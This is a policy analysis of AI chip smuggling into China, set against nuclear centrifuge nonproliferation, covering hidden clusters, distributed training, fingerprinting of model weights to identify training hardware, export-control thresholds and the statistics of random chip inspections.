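They are less confident when a state is trying to hide a cluster. They don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. The number of chips with no identified owner sets an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit is loose, since a million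 H100s could do nearly seven of the example runs at once, and there is no sign that one owner has collected the untraced chips.

Researchers at MIRI also think large sites are easier to detect than small ones. Scher and Thiergart call 100,000 H100s in one place "a large and likely detectable quantity", but they expect a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 if it already had the chips. A year later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rated satellite images as very useful for verifying clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and not useful at 100.

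Whether a cluster of 5,000 chips is large enough to matter depends on its purpose. It would take about eight years to do the example run, far too long to be useful. But DeepSeek-V3's chips would have drawn about 2.5 MW at the H100's rate, so the whole run could have taken place at a site the image program would probably have missed.

As methods improve, such sites will be able to produce more capable models. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, 10,000 H100s will be able to do the work of the 146,000 in the example after 14 months. If it improves by a factor of 2.7 a year, that will take 32 months. Satellites will therefore probably remain useful for finding frontier developers, whose sites keep growing, but they will become less useful for preventing anyone from reproducing an older model.

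### Can one run be spread over many sites?

A developer that can connect several sites doesn't need to put all its chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. The run still takes at least 120 MW in total, but no site draws more than about 6 MW. An inspector who checks only large sites would find none of them.

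Splitting a training run across sites slows it down, because the chips normally still have to pool their results at each step. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and must exchange two bytes for each parameter. That is 16 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds over a connection that carries a trillion bits a second. If the chips calculate for 20 seconds and then wait for the exchange, the run takes 80 percent longer. If they exchange results only once every 100 steps, the wait adds less than 1 percent, but each site works for longer without the other's results, and the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

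Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state determined to break an agreement would accept a run that cost 30 percent more. The 30 percent figure is hypothetical. If all the extra cost went to computing, the example run would need 38 sites instead of 30.

Large developers already train models across multiple sites. According to Scher and Thiergart, Google used several data centres for its first Gemini models, and outside estimates put the total at about 49,000 to 78,000 TPUs, in 12 to 19 groups of 4,096. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. That November, Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so they could work on the same model.

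These projects connect large, visible sites over fast private networks, so they don't prove that 30 small sites could do the same work. The evidence for small sites comes from much smaller runs. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. It reported that communication took about 17 percent of the time. Training on a trillion tokens used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than one eight-thousandth of the example run. A secret frontier run would need the scale of Google's projects but use sites closer in size to Prime Intellect's, and neither company has shown that this works.

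More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each of 30 sites independently had a 5 percent chance of being found, investigators would have a 79 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one would remove only a thirtieth of the chips, but investigators could then look for other sites with the same suppliers, staff or network connections.

Splitting a centrifuge programme between sites reduces its efficiency much less. In Iran Watch's calculation, one plant with 1,044 centrifuges needs 1,535 days to enrich enough natural uranium for five weapons, and two such plants need 768 days, almost exactly half. The plants don't have to exchange anything while they work, because the operator can combine their output at the end.

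Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding the data centres. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and a record of who received them is just as useful if the owner divides them among many buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same point about custody records and whistleblowers. People have to install and maintain the chips at every site, and any of them might talk. The discovery of Natanz gives some support to this, since an opposition group announced the site before outside analysts identified it.

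Tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips may already be in China, and investigators would have to trace them through dealers who have an incentive to keep poor records.

### What is inside the building?

Finding a data centre doesn't show whether its owner has broken any export rule. A Chinese site may contain Huawei's chips, Nvidia chips bought legally, smuggled chips or a mixture, and all of them need power and cooling.

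Epoch often knows a site's power but not its chips, so it infers the chip type from what the owner is likely to have bought. The chip type greatly affects the estimate of a site's computing capacity, as Epoch's revised estimate for Wuhu showed. At Amazon's site in Indiana, which uses Trainium chips, 100 MW of computing hardware provides 79,000 H100e, compared with 124,000 at Abilene. Epoch also warns that it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use.

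Lava, the Israeli security company that found B300s in China Telecom's network, had the opposite problem, because it knew what the chips were but not where they were. According to Tom's Hardware, it identified the 32 chips through DCGM Exporter, a tool that data-centre operators install to monitor Nvidia hardware and that outsiders can sometimes reach over the internet. Since the B300 is a banned model, identifying the chips was enough to show that something had gone wrong, but not how they had got there or how many others China Telecom might have.

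Thirty-two B300s fill four servers and count as about 80 H100e. They would draw 64 kW at Abilene's 2 kW per chip, far too little to spot in a satellite image. Nvidia has said it is working on software that can locate its chips, but had not released it when Tom's Hardware reported Lava's discovery.

Investigators can sometimes draw conclusions from the absence of a site, as prosecutors did when they alleged that OBON had nowhere to run the servers it bought. Otherwise they need records, informants or permission to go inside. Once inside, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and read their model numbers, or see whether the hall at Isfahan contains centrifuges. But Iran has not let the IAEA into any of its enrichment plants since June 2025, and no international agency has the right to inspect Chinese data centres for smuggled chips.

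## What is a shipment worth if it falls short?

A state that gets half the centrifuges it wanted can usually still make its bomb, but it takes longer. A developer that gets half the accelerators can train a smaller model on time or the same model late, and it can use the chips for other work in between. Nuclear smuggling is all or nothing for enriched uranium, but not for the machines that enrich it. Even a small number of smuggled chips is useful, though some jobs can't be done with so few.

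### What each extra machine adds

Bomb material does come in steps. By the IAEA's measure, the number of weapons a state can make from its weapons-grade uranium is

weapons = kilograms of uranium-235 ÷ 25, rounded down

so 24 kg gives none, 25 kg gives one and 49 kg still gives one. The first step is worth the most, unless the state would use up its only bomb in a test.

Centrifuges don't follow that curve, because their number determines how fast uranium is enriched. At 0.9 SWU a year each, 6,000 IR-1s enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in a year, 3,000 take two years and 1,500 take four. Half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium made this year can still be used next year, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

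The delay increases the risk that outsiders will discover the plant. If they have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it on any given day, their chance is 31 percent within one year and 52 percent within two.

A very small shipment can be worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the uranium the state already has. Each of Iran's first cascades had 164 IR-1s, which together would deliver about 148 SWU a year. At that rate, one cascade would need 36 years to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from natural uranium. Starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent, it would need ten months, if the operator could arrange the machines to reach weapons grade. A large shipment can also be useless if it lacks one kind of part. Libya's P-2 components, for example, arrived without rotors.

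Even one accelerator is useful, but there are thresholds here too, because large models need many chips to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot recommends at least 64 of Nvidia's H20s to run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. A buyer with 50 would probably have to use a smaller model.

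| Chips | What they can do |
|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Run a small model |
| 64 H20s | Run Kimi K3 |
| 2,048 H800s | Train DeepSeek-V3 in 57 days |
| 146,000 H100s | Complete the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |

A buyer with too few chips for the job in one row can still do the jobs in the rows above it. This is the main difference from bomb material, because a buyer with too little for one bomb has no smaller job to use it for.

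A shortfall also sets a developer back less than one might expect from the number of missing chips. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a run half the size of today's largest uses as much compute as the leaders' largest run five months ago, and a run a tenth of the size uses as much as their largest 17 months ago. A developer that loses 90 percent of its chips therefore falls about 17 months behind in training compute, and it can match the leaders' models from that time if its methods are as good as theirs were then.

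### Half a delivery, worked through

Suppose a state orders 6,000 IR-1s and a developer orders 150,000 H100s, all due on the first day of the year, but only half of each order gets through.

| | Full delivery | Half delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs' worth in a year, from natural uranium | 1 | 0, with half the work done |
| Bombs' worth in a year, from 5% uranium | 3 | 1 |
| Time for one bomb's worth, from 60% uranium | 9 days | 17 days |
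| Time for the example run | 97 days | 195 days |
| Largest run in 100 days | 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Example runs in a year | 3 | 1 |

After a year, the state with 3,000 centrifuges has no bomb if it started from natural uranium, but it needs only one more year. If it started from uranium enriched to 5 percent, it already has enough for one weapon. If it started from uranium enriched to 60 percent, losing half the machines delayed it by about a week.

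The developer with 75,000 H100s can complete the example run and have 170 days left for experiments or serving users. Or it can train a model for 100 days with about 12 times the computing used for GPT-4.

The shortfall hurts the developer's research more than its final run. The example run takes 14.6 million chip-days however many chips the developer owns. With 150,000 chips, that leaves 40 million chip-days in the year for everything else, and with 75,000 it leaves fewer than 13 million. Halving the delivery cuts the rest of the programme by more than two-thirds. The final run would take up 53 percent of the developer's computing, compared with 23 percent at most for the companies that Denain and Wu studied, so a sensible developer would probably choose a smaller run.

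Goods usually arrive over time, which softens the effect of a shortfall. Suppose machines arrive at a steady rate and start work at once. The total work done then grows with the square of the time, so

time needed = √(2 × work ÷ (output per machine × machines arriving per year))

At 6,000 IR-1s a year, the state has enough enriched uranium for its first bomb after 17 months. At 3,000 a year, it takes 24 months. Halving a steady inflow lengthens the wait by 41 percent instead of doubling it, because machines that arrived early keep working. If the developer could add chips to the example run as they arrived, the run would take about nine months at 150,000 H100s a year and a little over 12 months at 75,000.

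### Copying the machine and copying the model

A state can copy leaked centrifuges, as Iran and North Korea did with the ones A. Q. Khan supplied, so a count of them can badly understate their value. For a state with decent workshops, the first few centrifuges are worth far more than the next few hundred.

Owning an H100 does not help a company make another one. That takes an advanced chip factory, and Chinese factories have struggled to match the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. The closest equivalent to Khan's parts is the die, the finished piece of silicon inside a chip. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, some in violation of US rules. It adds that Huawei stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before the controls took effect.

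Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies and counts as about 0.75 H100e. If all three million dies had gone into working 910Cs, they would supply about 1.1 million H100e, well above Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips. The true figure is lower, since some dies were for other products and some will have failed.

The dies gave Huawei chips to sell but not necessarily the ability to make more. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports a December 2025 letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China. He argued that Huawei's next chip would be a step backwards once the company had to rely on Chinese factories. If he was right, the dies Huawei bought helped its future production less than Khan's samples helped Iran's.

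Once an AI model is trained, copying it costs almost nothing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the trained parameters needed to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot soon ran out of chips to serve the model and put new subscribers on a waiting list, while many other companies began to offer it on their own hardware. The chips used to train a model can therefore benefit people who never had access to them. But running the model still takes chips, and serving more users takes more of them.

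### Did Chinese developers train on banned chips?

Epoch estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing at the end of 2025. The estimate counts chips that arrived but doesn't show who used them or for what. Evidence about their use comes from anonymous sources, US officials and, since November 2026, the models themselves.

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) taken from data centres abroad. The data centres were dismantled after inspectors had approved the installations, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Wall Street Pit's *Nvidia Denies DeepSeek Is Using Its Banned Blackwell Chips* reports that Nvidia said it had no credible evidence of such "phantom datacenters" but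 would investigate any tip.

Two months later a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment (The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*).

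In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, made a similar claim about Moonshot, saying it had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused it of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's best models, to develop Kimi K3. Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen report in *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* that Moonshot did not immediately respond and that the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

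None of these claims came with technical evidence. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a nonprofit research group, published some in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The paper covers models whose weights anyone can download. Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies match Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100, H800 and H200.

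The method relies on how training begins, when software fills the model's weights with random-looking numbers. A starting number, called the seed, determines the sequence, and the software divides the work among the chip's processing units. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The pattern depends on how many units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

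Training changes most of the weights but leaves some almost untouched, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced these surviving weights. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he then ran the software on a real B300, which exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights, while an H100 reproduced none. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

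DePue also estimated how many chips each run needed, from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

| Model | Developer | Matching chips | Best estimate for the run | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
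| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, may be a version of K3 with extra training, so the evidence probably covers five separate runs.

The match is strong evidence about which chips created the starting numbers, but weaker evidence about which chips did the training. A developer could create those numbers on one machine and train on others, although it would have little reason to. An AMD chip with about half of its units switched off can also produce the same layout. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently, but for the other five models he could say only that it was very unlikely. The weights also can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law.

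Outside checks have been limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he doesn't name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites a 14 November analysis that found public test data for only five sets of weights, and none for V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. By then, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Neither Kasanmascheff nor Tom's Hardware quotes a reply from any of the four developers.

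Separately, Bloomberg reported in November that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 B300 servers inside China, and Moonshot disputes the documents behind the report, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, about a tenth of what DePue thinks K3 needed.

The accounts of K3 don't fully agree. The Information's sources said Moonshot used Blackwells at two Chinese companies, neither of which had enough, and had to link eight-chip servers across data centres. Nvidia's eight-chip servers normally hold B200s or B300s, but K3's weights match the GB200 or GB300, which usually come in racks of 72. The weights therefore fit Kratsios's claim better. Both accounts could still be true if Moonshot started the model on one set of chips and used others later.

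If the report about linked servers is right, an unusually skilled team connected the roughly 310 eight-chip servers needed for a run on 2,500 chips, which partly answers whether scattered chips can be combined. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* relays a claim that smugglers and their customers prefer servers of this kind, so developers may be able to link much of the smuggled supply in this way. But 146,000 H100s would fill more than 18,000 such servers, and nobody has shown that a developer could connect that many across dozens of owners.

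The estimates also show that these models required little leakage. The five runs together took roughly 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwells, or 16,500 to 23,000 H100e at about 2.5 each. That is around 3 percent of Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. This compares only scale, because some of the chips used in the runs may have been abroad, and it leaves out the experiments before the final runs.

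### Chips that China can get without smugglers

The value of a smuggled chip depends on what else the buyer can get. If lawful chips are plentiful, a smuggled one adds little.

On paper, American licences could have supplied more computing than smuggling did. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, which relays figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If each chip counts as one H100e, as the H200 does, the approvals come to six times what the example run needs and a third more than Epoch's median estimate for smuggling.

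But hardly any of these chips seem to have arrived. About ten companies had permission to buy H200s by May, and none had received any. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. Tencent gains no computing power from a licence for 150,000 chips until they are delivered. The largest known lawful supply has been of H20s. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States stopped those sales in April 2025. Epoch AI counts them as about 220,000 H100e, a third of its median estimate for smuggled chips.

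Renting has probably mattered more than the new licences. According to Unemployment Labs, The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is about 90,000 H100e, three times the largest known delivery of smuggled servers to a single named owner. ByteDance could complete the example run on them in about 160 days. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* cites an Epoch estimate that Malaysia imported about 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, though many will serve non-Chinese customers.

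Tom's Hardware wrote in November that renting Blackwells abroad still appeared to be legal for Chinese companies. A new US rule now sets a threshold above which providers need a licence. For companies that want to own the chips, Commerce Department guidance from May 2026 confirms that exports to anywhere in the world can require a licence if the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China, Kasanmascheff notes.

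A rented chip in Malaysia is as useful for training as a smuggled one in Shanghai, and the customer doesn't have to worry about repairs or support. Renting is less secure in the long run, because the United States can press the owner of a foreign data centre to drop a customer but can't recall a server that is already in China. A developer that expects tighter rules therefore has reason to pay more for smuggled chips, even while renting is legal.

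Chinese chips can replace imported ones better in some jobs than in others. The best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the first and largest phase of training big models. Z.ai is a partial exception, since it trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points to a weakness in networking. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, but at less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's connections. A researcher at a large Chinese company told The Information that domestic accelerators were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and had a waiting list of several months.

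Developers' disclosures give a similar picture, but they have large gaps. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site in May 2026, found that many American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. But not every recent Chinese model needed them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on another kind of specialised AI chip, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the model's weights.

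Domestic chips can also make smuggled chips more valuable. Suppose a developer has 10,000 smuggled Nvidia chips and needs half of them to serve users. If it serves those users with Huawei chips instead, it can use all 10,000 Nvidia chips for research and training, which domestic chips do badly.

### Has leakage defeated the controls?

Those who think so can point to Kimi K3. Moonshot says its performance approaches that of Anthropic's Fable, and on DePue's estimate the final run needed only 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells. If so, a supply of smuggled or rented chips far smaller than an American cluster was enough for a model close to the frontier, and Moonshot then released the weights publicly. Scarcity may even have helped Chinese developers become more efficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that it probably encouraged many of their innovations, and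 notes that Chinese chip production sped up while the controls were in force, though the controls may not have been the cause.

If Kratsios is right about distillation, K3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of its performance would come from the chips Anthropic used to train Fable. The US State Department claimed in April that distilled models can match the originals on selected tests without matching their full performance, which would also make the gap look smaller than it is. Both the department's claim and Moonshot's call for caution, because the department was campaigning against distillation at the time and Moonshot was describing its own product.

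Analysts on the other side argue that total computing power still decides who leads. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that it was wrong to conclude from DeepSeek that companies can develop and serve strong models without huge numbers of advanced chips, though he saw "some merit" in parts of the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China. IFP estimated in 2025 that the United States had about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China. It also notes that Chinese companies repeatedly name the chip shortage as their biggest obstacle. Moonshot's waiting list is a recent example.

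A rough calculation shows how much smuggling narrows the gap. On Epoch's median, China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 1.3 million were legal or domestic. Smuggling therefore multiplied its computing by 1.5. The amount of computing a frontier run needs, in H100e, has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, so in time the gain is

12 × ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3.6 ≈ 4 months

Smuggling gains China about two months at Epoch's lower bound and about seven at its upper bound. By the same formula, a fivefold American lead in computing power amounts to about 15 months, and would be about 19 without smuggling. The calculation treats each country's chips as one pool, which favours China because its smuggled chips have many owners. It also measures computing power rather than model quality, so it leaves out whatever Chinese developers gain from better methods or distillation.

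Lawful sales could have a larger effect than smuggling has had. In a later analysis, IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. That analysis started from an advantage larger than fivefold, so it must use a different measure from the 2025 estimate. The result depends on how many chips China would buy and how far developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 can't do, unlike Blackwells.

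Whether four months matters depends on what the control is for. If the United States wants its companies to stay ahead, smuggling on the scale Epoch estimates has reduced their lead but left most of it intact. If it wants to stop Chinese companies from training a model like K3, it would have to block nearly all leakage. Cutting the 660,000 smuggled H100e by 90 percent would still leave 66,000, not counting any chips rented in Malaysia. That would be enough for ten simultaneous training runs, each using 2,500 Blackwells, or about 6,300 H100e.

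## At what number should a rule or an inspector take notice?

The thresholds that governments and researchers have chosen for AI chips range from 16 to 25,000. A draft treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, while a 2023 report on smuggling set the level at which export controls would partly fail at 25,000 chips a year. Inspectors would need far more checks to enforce a low threshold. A few hundred random checks would probably reveal that a frontier cluster's worth of chips was missing from the world's stock, but noticing the loss of 16 would take more than three million.

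### The thresholds and the reasons for them

The IAEA sets an amount of material and a time limit for detecting its loss. The amount, called the significant quantity, is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 75 kg in low-enriched uranium. The time limits, called timeliness goals, are traditionally one month for fresh highly enriched uranium or plutonium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. They reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, but a fast enrichment plant can shorten that time. In May 2025 Iran's centrifuges could in theory have turned 5 percent uranium into enough material for a bomb in about ten days, so a yearly inspection would have come far too late.

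The United States has set its newest threshold in computing power. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. National Law Review (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of access to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

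12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or about 300 GB200s, a little over four racks.

How BIS arrived at 12 million is unclear, but the figure makes some sense as a limit on training. About 760 H100s would reach the limit, and they would take 153 days to train DeepSeek-V3 and 53 years to complete the example run. A Chinese company just under the limit could therefore train a model like DeepSeek-V3, but not one near the frontier.

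Dividing the chips among several sites doesn't necessarily avoid the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS adds up "linked data centers", separate sites that a physical or digital network joins into a single pool. Twenty sites with 700 H100s each would count as 14,000 if a developer trained one model across them. Unconnected sites might each stay under the limit and could still serve users. But A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) counts sites that share workloads or balance resources as linked, so sending each user's question to the least busy site might link them.

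It also matters whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. National Law Review describes access for "a company", while the two law firms refer to companies in the plural. If each customer has its own limit, a data centre with ten such customers could provide up to 7,600 H100s without a licence.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that provided this much access before publication has 90 days to obtain a licence, which works out to 17 February 2027. The 36,000 Blackwells reportedly going to Malaysia for ByteDance are about 120 times the limit. The rule excludes systems that only recommend products or content. That exclusion might cover chips that rank TikTok videos, but A&O Shearman notes that it does not apply to any system that generates text, images or software.

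Under the rule, exporting even one covered chip to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil requires a licence unless the user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In that case, the exporter must report the shipment.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, was more generous and would have let a company in a partly restricted country import 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values these chips at $42.5 million and notes that the rule set no limit for the country as a whole. Eighty-six shell companies could together have imported enough chips for the example run.

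The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what they estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and require approval for runs above 10^22. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods will let the same amount of training produce more capable models. Owners could keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The chip limit therefore makes the ban much harder to evade than the approval requirement.

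In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) "somewhat arbitrarily" defined smuggling large enough to undermine the controls as more than 25,000 A100s or H100s a year. That is roughly the number of A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. They thought it could sustain at least one Chinese developer for about five years. The threshold is now out of date, since 25,000 H100s would need 584 days for the example run. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 is also 11 times the threshold. Grunewald and Aird had given smugglers about a 20 percent chance of exceeding the threshold in 2025 if they tried.

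CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published the same month, set a target of limiting smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one developer needs. This is consistent with Grunewald and Aird, who were describing a control that has partly failed, whereas CNAS was describing one that works.

| Threshold | Number | What it counts | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
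| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100e | Chips kept together outside monitored sites | Prohibition |
| US rule of November 2026 | 760 H100s | Access provided to Chinese companies | The exporter needs a licence |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | 1,700 H100s | Imports per company per year | The exporter needs a licence |
| Grunewald and Aird | 25,000 A100s or H100s | Smuggling into China per year | Nothing automatic |

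### Why the numbers are so far apart

The highest number in the table is about 1,600 times the lowest, partly because the two measure different things. The lowest, 16, applies to chips held in one place, while the highest, 25,000, applies to chips entering a whole country in a year, which many owners would share. The chips also differ, since 25,000 A100s have the same total 16-bit speed as only about 7,900 H100s.

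The thresholds differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Grunewald and Aird asked how many chips would keep a Chinese developer competitive, so their answer rises as the frontier advances. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from secretly training a dangerous model, which takes fewer chips as training methods improve. The American limit falls between the two because BIS wants to keep Chinese companies away from large clusters without requiring a licence for every small rental.

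A government can usually set a lower threshold if crossing it only means paperwork. MIRI's proposal is an exception, since it combines the lowest threshold with an outright ban. Scher and colleagues accept that burden because they believe superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely has little reason to monitor the owner of three eight-chip servers.

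Any fixed chip threshold will eventually be too low to track the frontier and too high to block a particular capability. The IAEA's 25 kg threshold doesn't have this problem.

### How many chips must an inspector check?

Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector picks chips at random and asks to see each one. If M chips are missing out of N, the chance of finding at least one gap in n checks is about

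1 − (1 − M/N)^n

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of detecting that at least one is missing. If only 10 are missing, the same confidence requires about 26,000 checks. CNAS's version of the formula gives about 30,000 because it allows the same chip to be checked twice. If a single chip is missing, the inspector has to check 95,000.

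The table applies this to the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's data, treating them all as equally powerful.

| Chips missing | What the number represents | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 146,000 | The example run | 410 |
| 25,000 | Grunewald and Aird's threshold | 2,400 |
| 2,500 | The estimated run for Kimi K3 | 24,000 |
| 760 | The US limit on remote access | 79,000 |
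| 16 | MIRI's limit | 3.4 million |

A large requirement therefore makes a strategic diversion easy to notice, because the missing chips are a sizeable share of the total, but small leaks are nearly impossible to rule out. Inspectors have an easier task with uranium in this respect. The 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent needed for one bomb was about a tenth of Iran's stock in May 2025, whereas the chips for Kimi K3 are about one in 8,000 of the world's.

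These results depend on several assumptions that smugglers will try to violate. The register must be complete, because an unrecorded chip can't be sampled. The owner must not know in advance which chips the inspector will choose, and must not have time to borrow replacements.

The sample also has to be drawn from the whole register. Suppose the 100,000 chips are split equally among 100 data centres and all 1,000 missing chips belong to one of them. An inspector who checks 300 chips chosen at random across all the sites still has a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. An inspector who saves on travel by choosing three sites at random and checking 100 chips at each has a 3 percent chance of detecting it.

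Each check must also test the hardware. An inspector who only looks at boxes and labels would miss dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case, however many he checks. If a better test detects half of the dummies, the inspector needs about 600 checks instead of 300.

Finally, a gap isn't proof of smuggling. If honest owners have sent half a percent of their chips for repair or recorded them wrongly, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one gap even if no chips were smuggled. Somebody has to investigate each gap to find out what caused it.

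### What would the inspections cost?

CNAS proposed a register of exported chips and random checks. Owners would post the chosen chips to one of 30 American commercial offices at short notice, and staff would check their identity and look for tampering. One check a year for every 2,000 chips would give a 90 percent chance of noticing the loss of 10,000 chips within any six months. For 20.2 million chips, that means about 10,000 checks a year.

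At $200 per check plus almost $11 million in fixed costs, the programme would cost about $13 million a year, a quarter of BIS's 2024 enforcement budget. But sending chips by post has become less practical since 2023 because GB200s come in pairs on larger boards.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the cost of inspecting chips under a possible treaty with the cost of IAEA inspections, in terms of the number of visits, the number of items examined and the economic loss from interrupting work.

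| Measure | IAEA | Chips |
|---|---|---|
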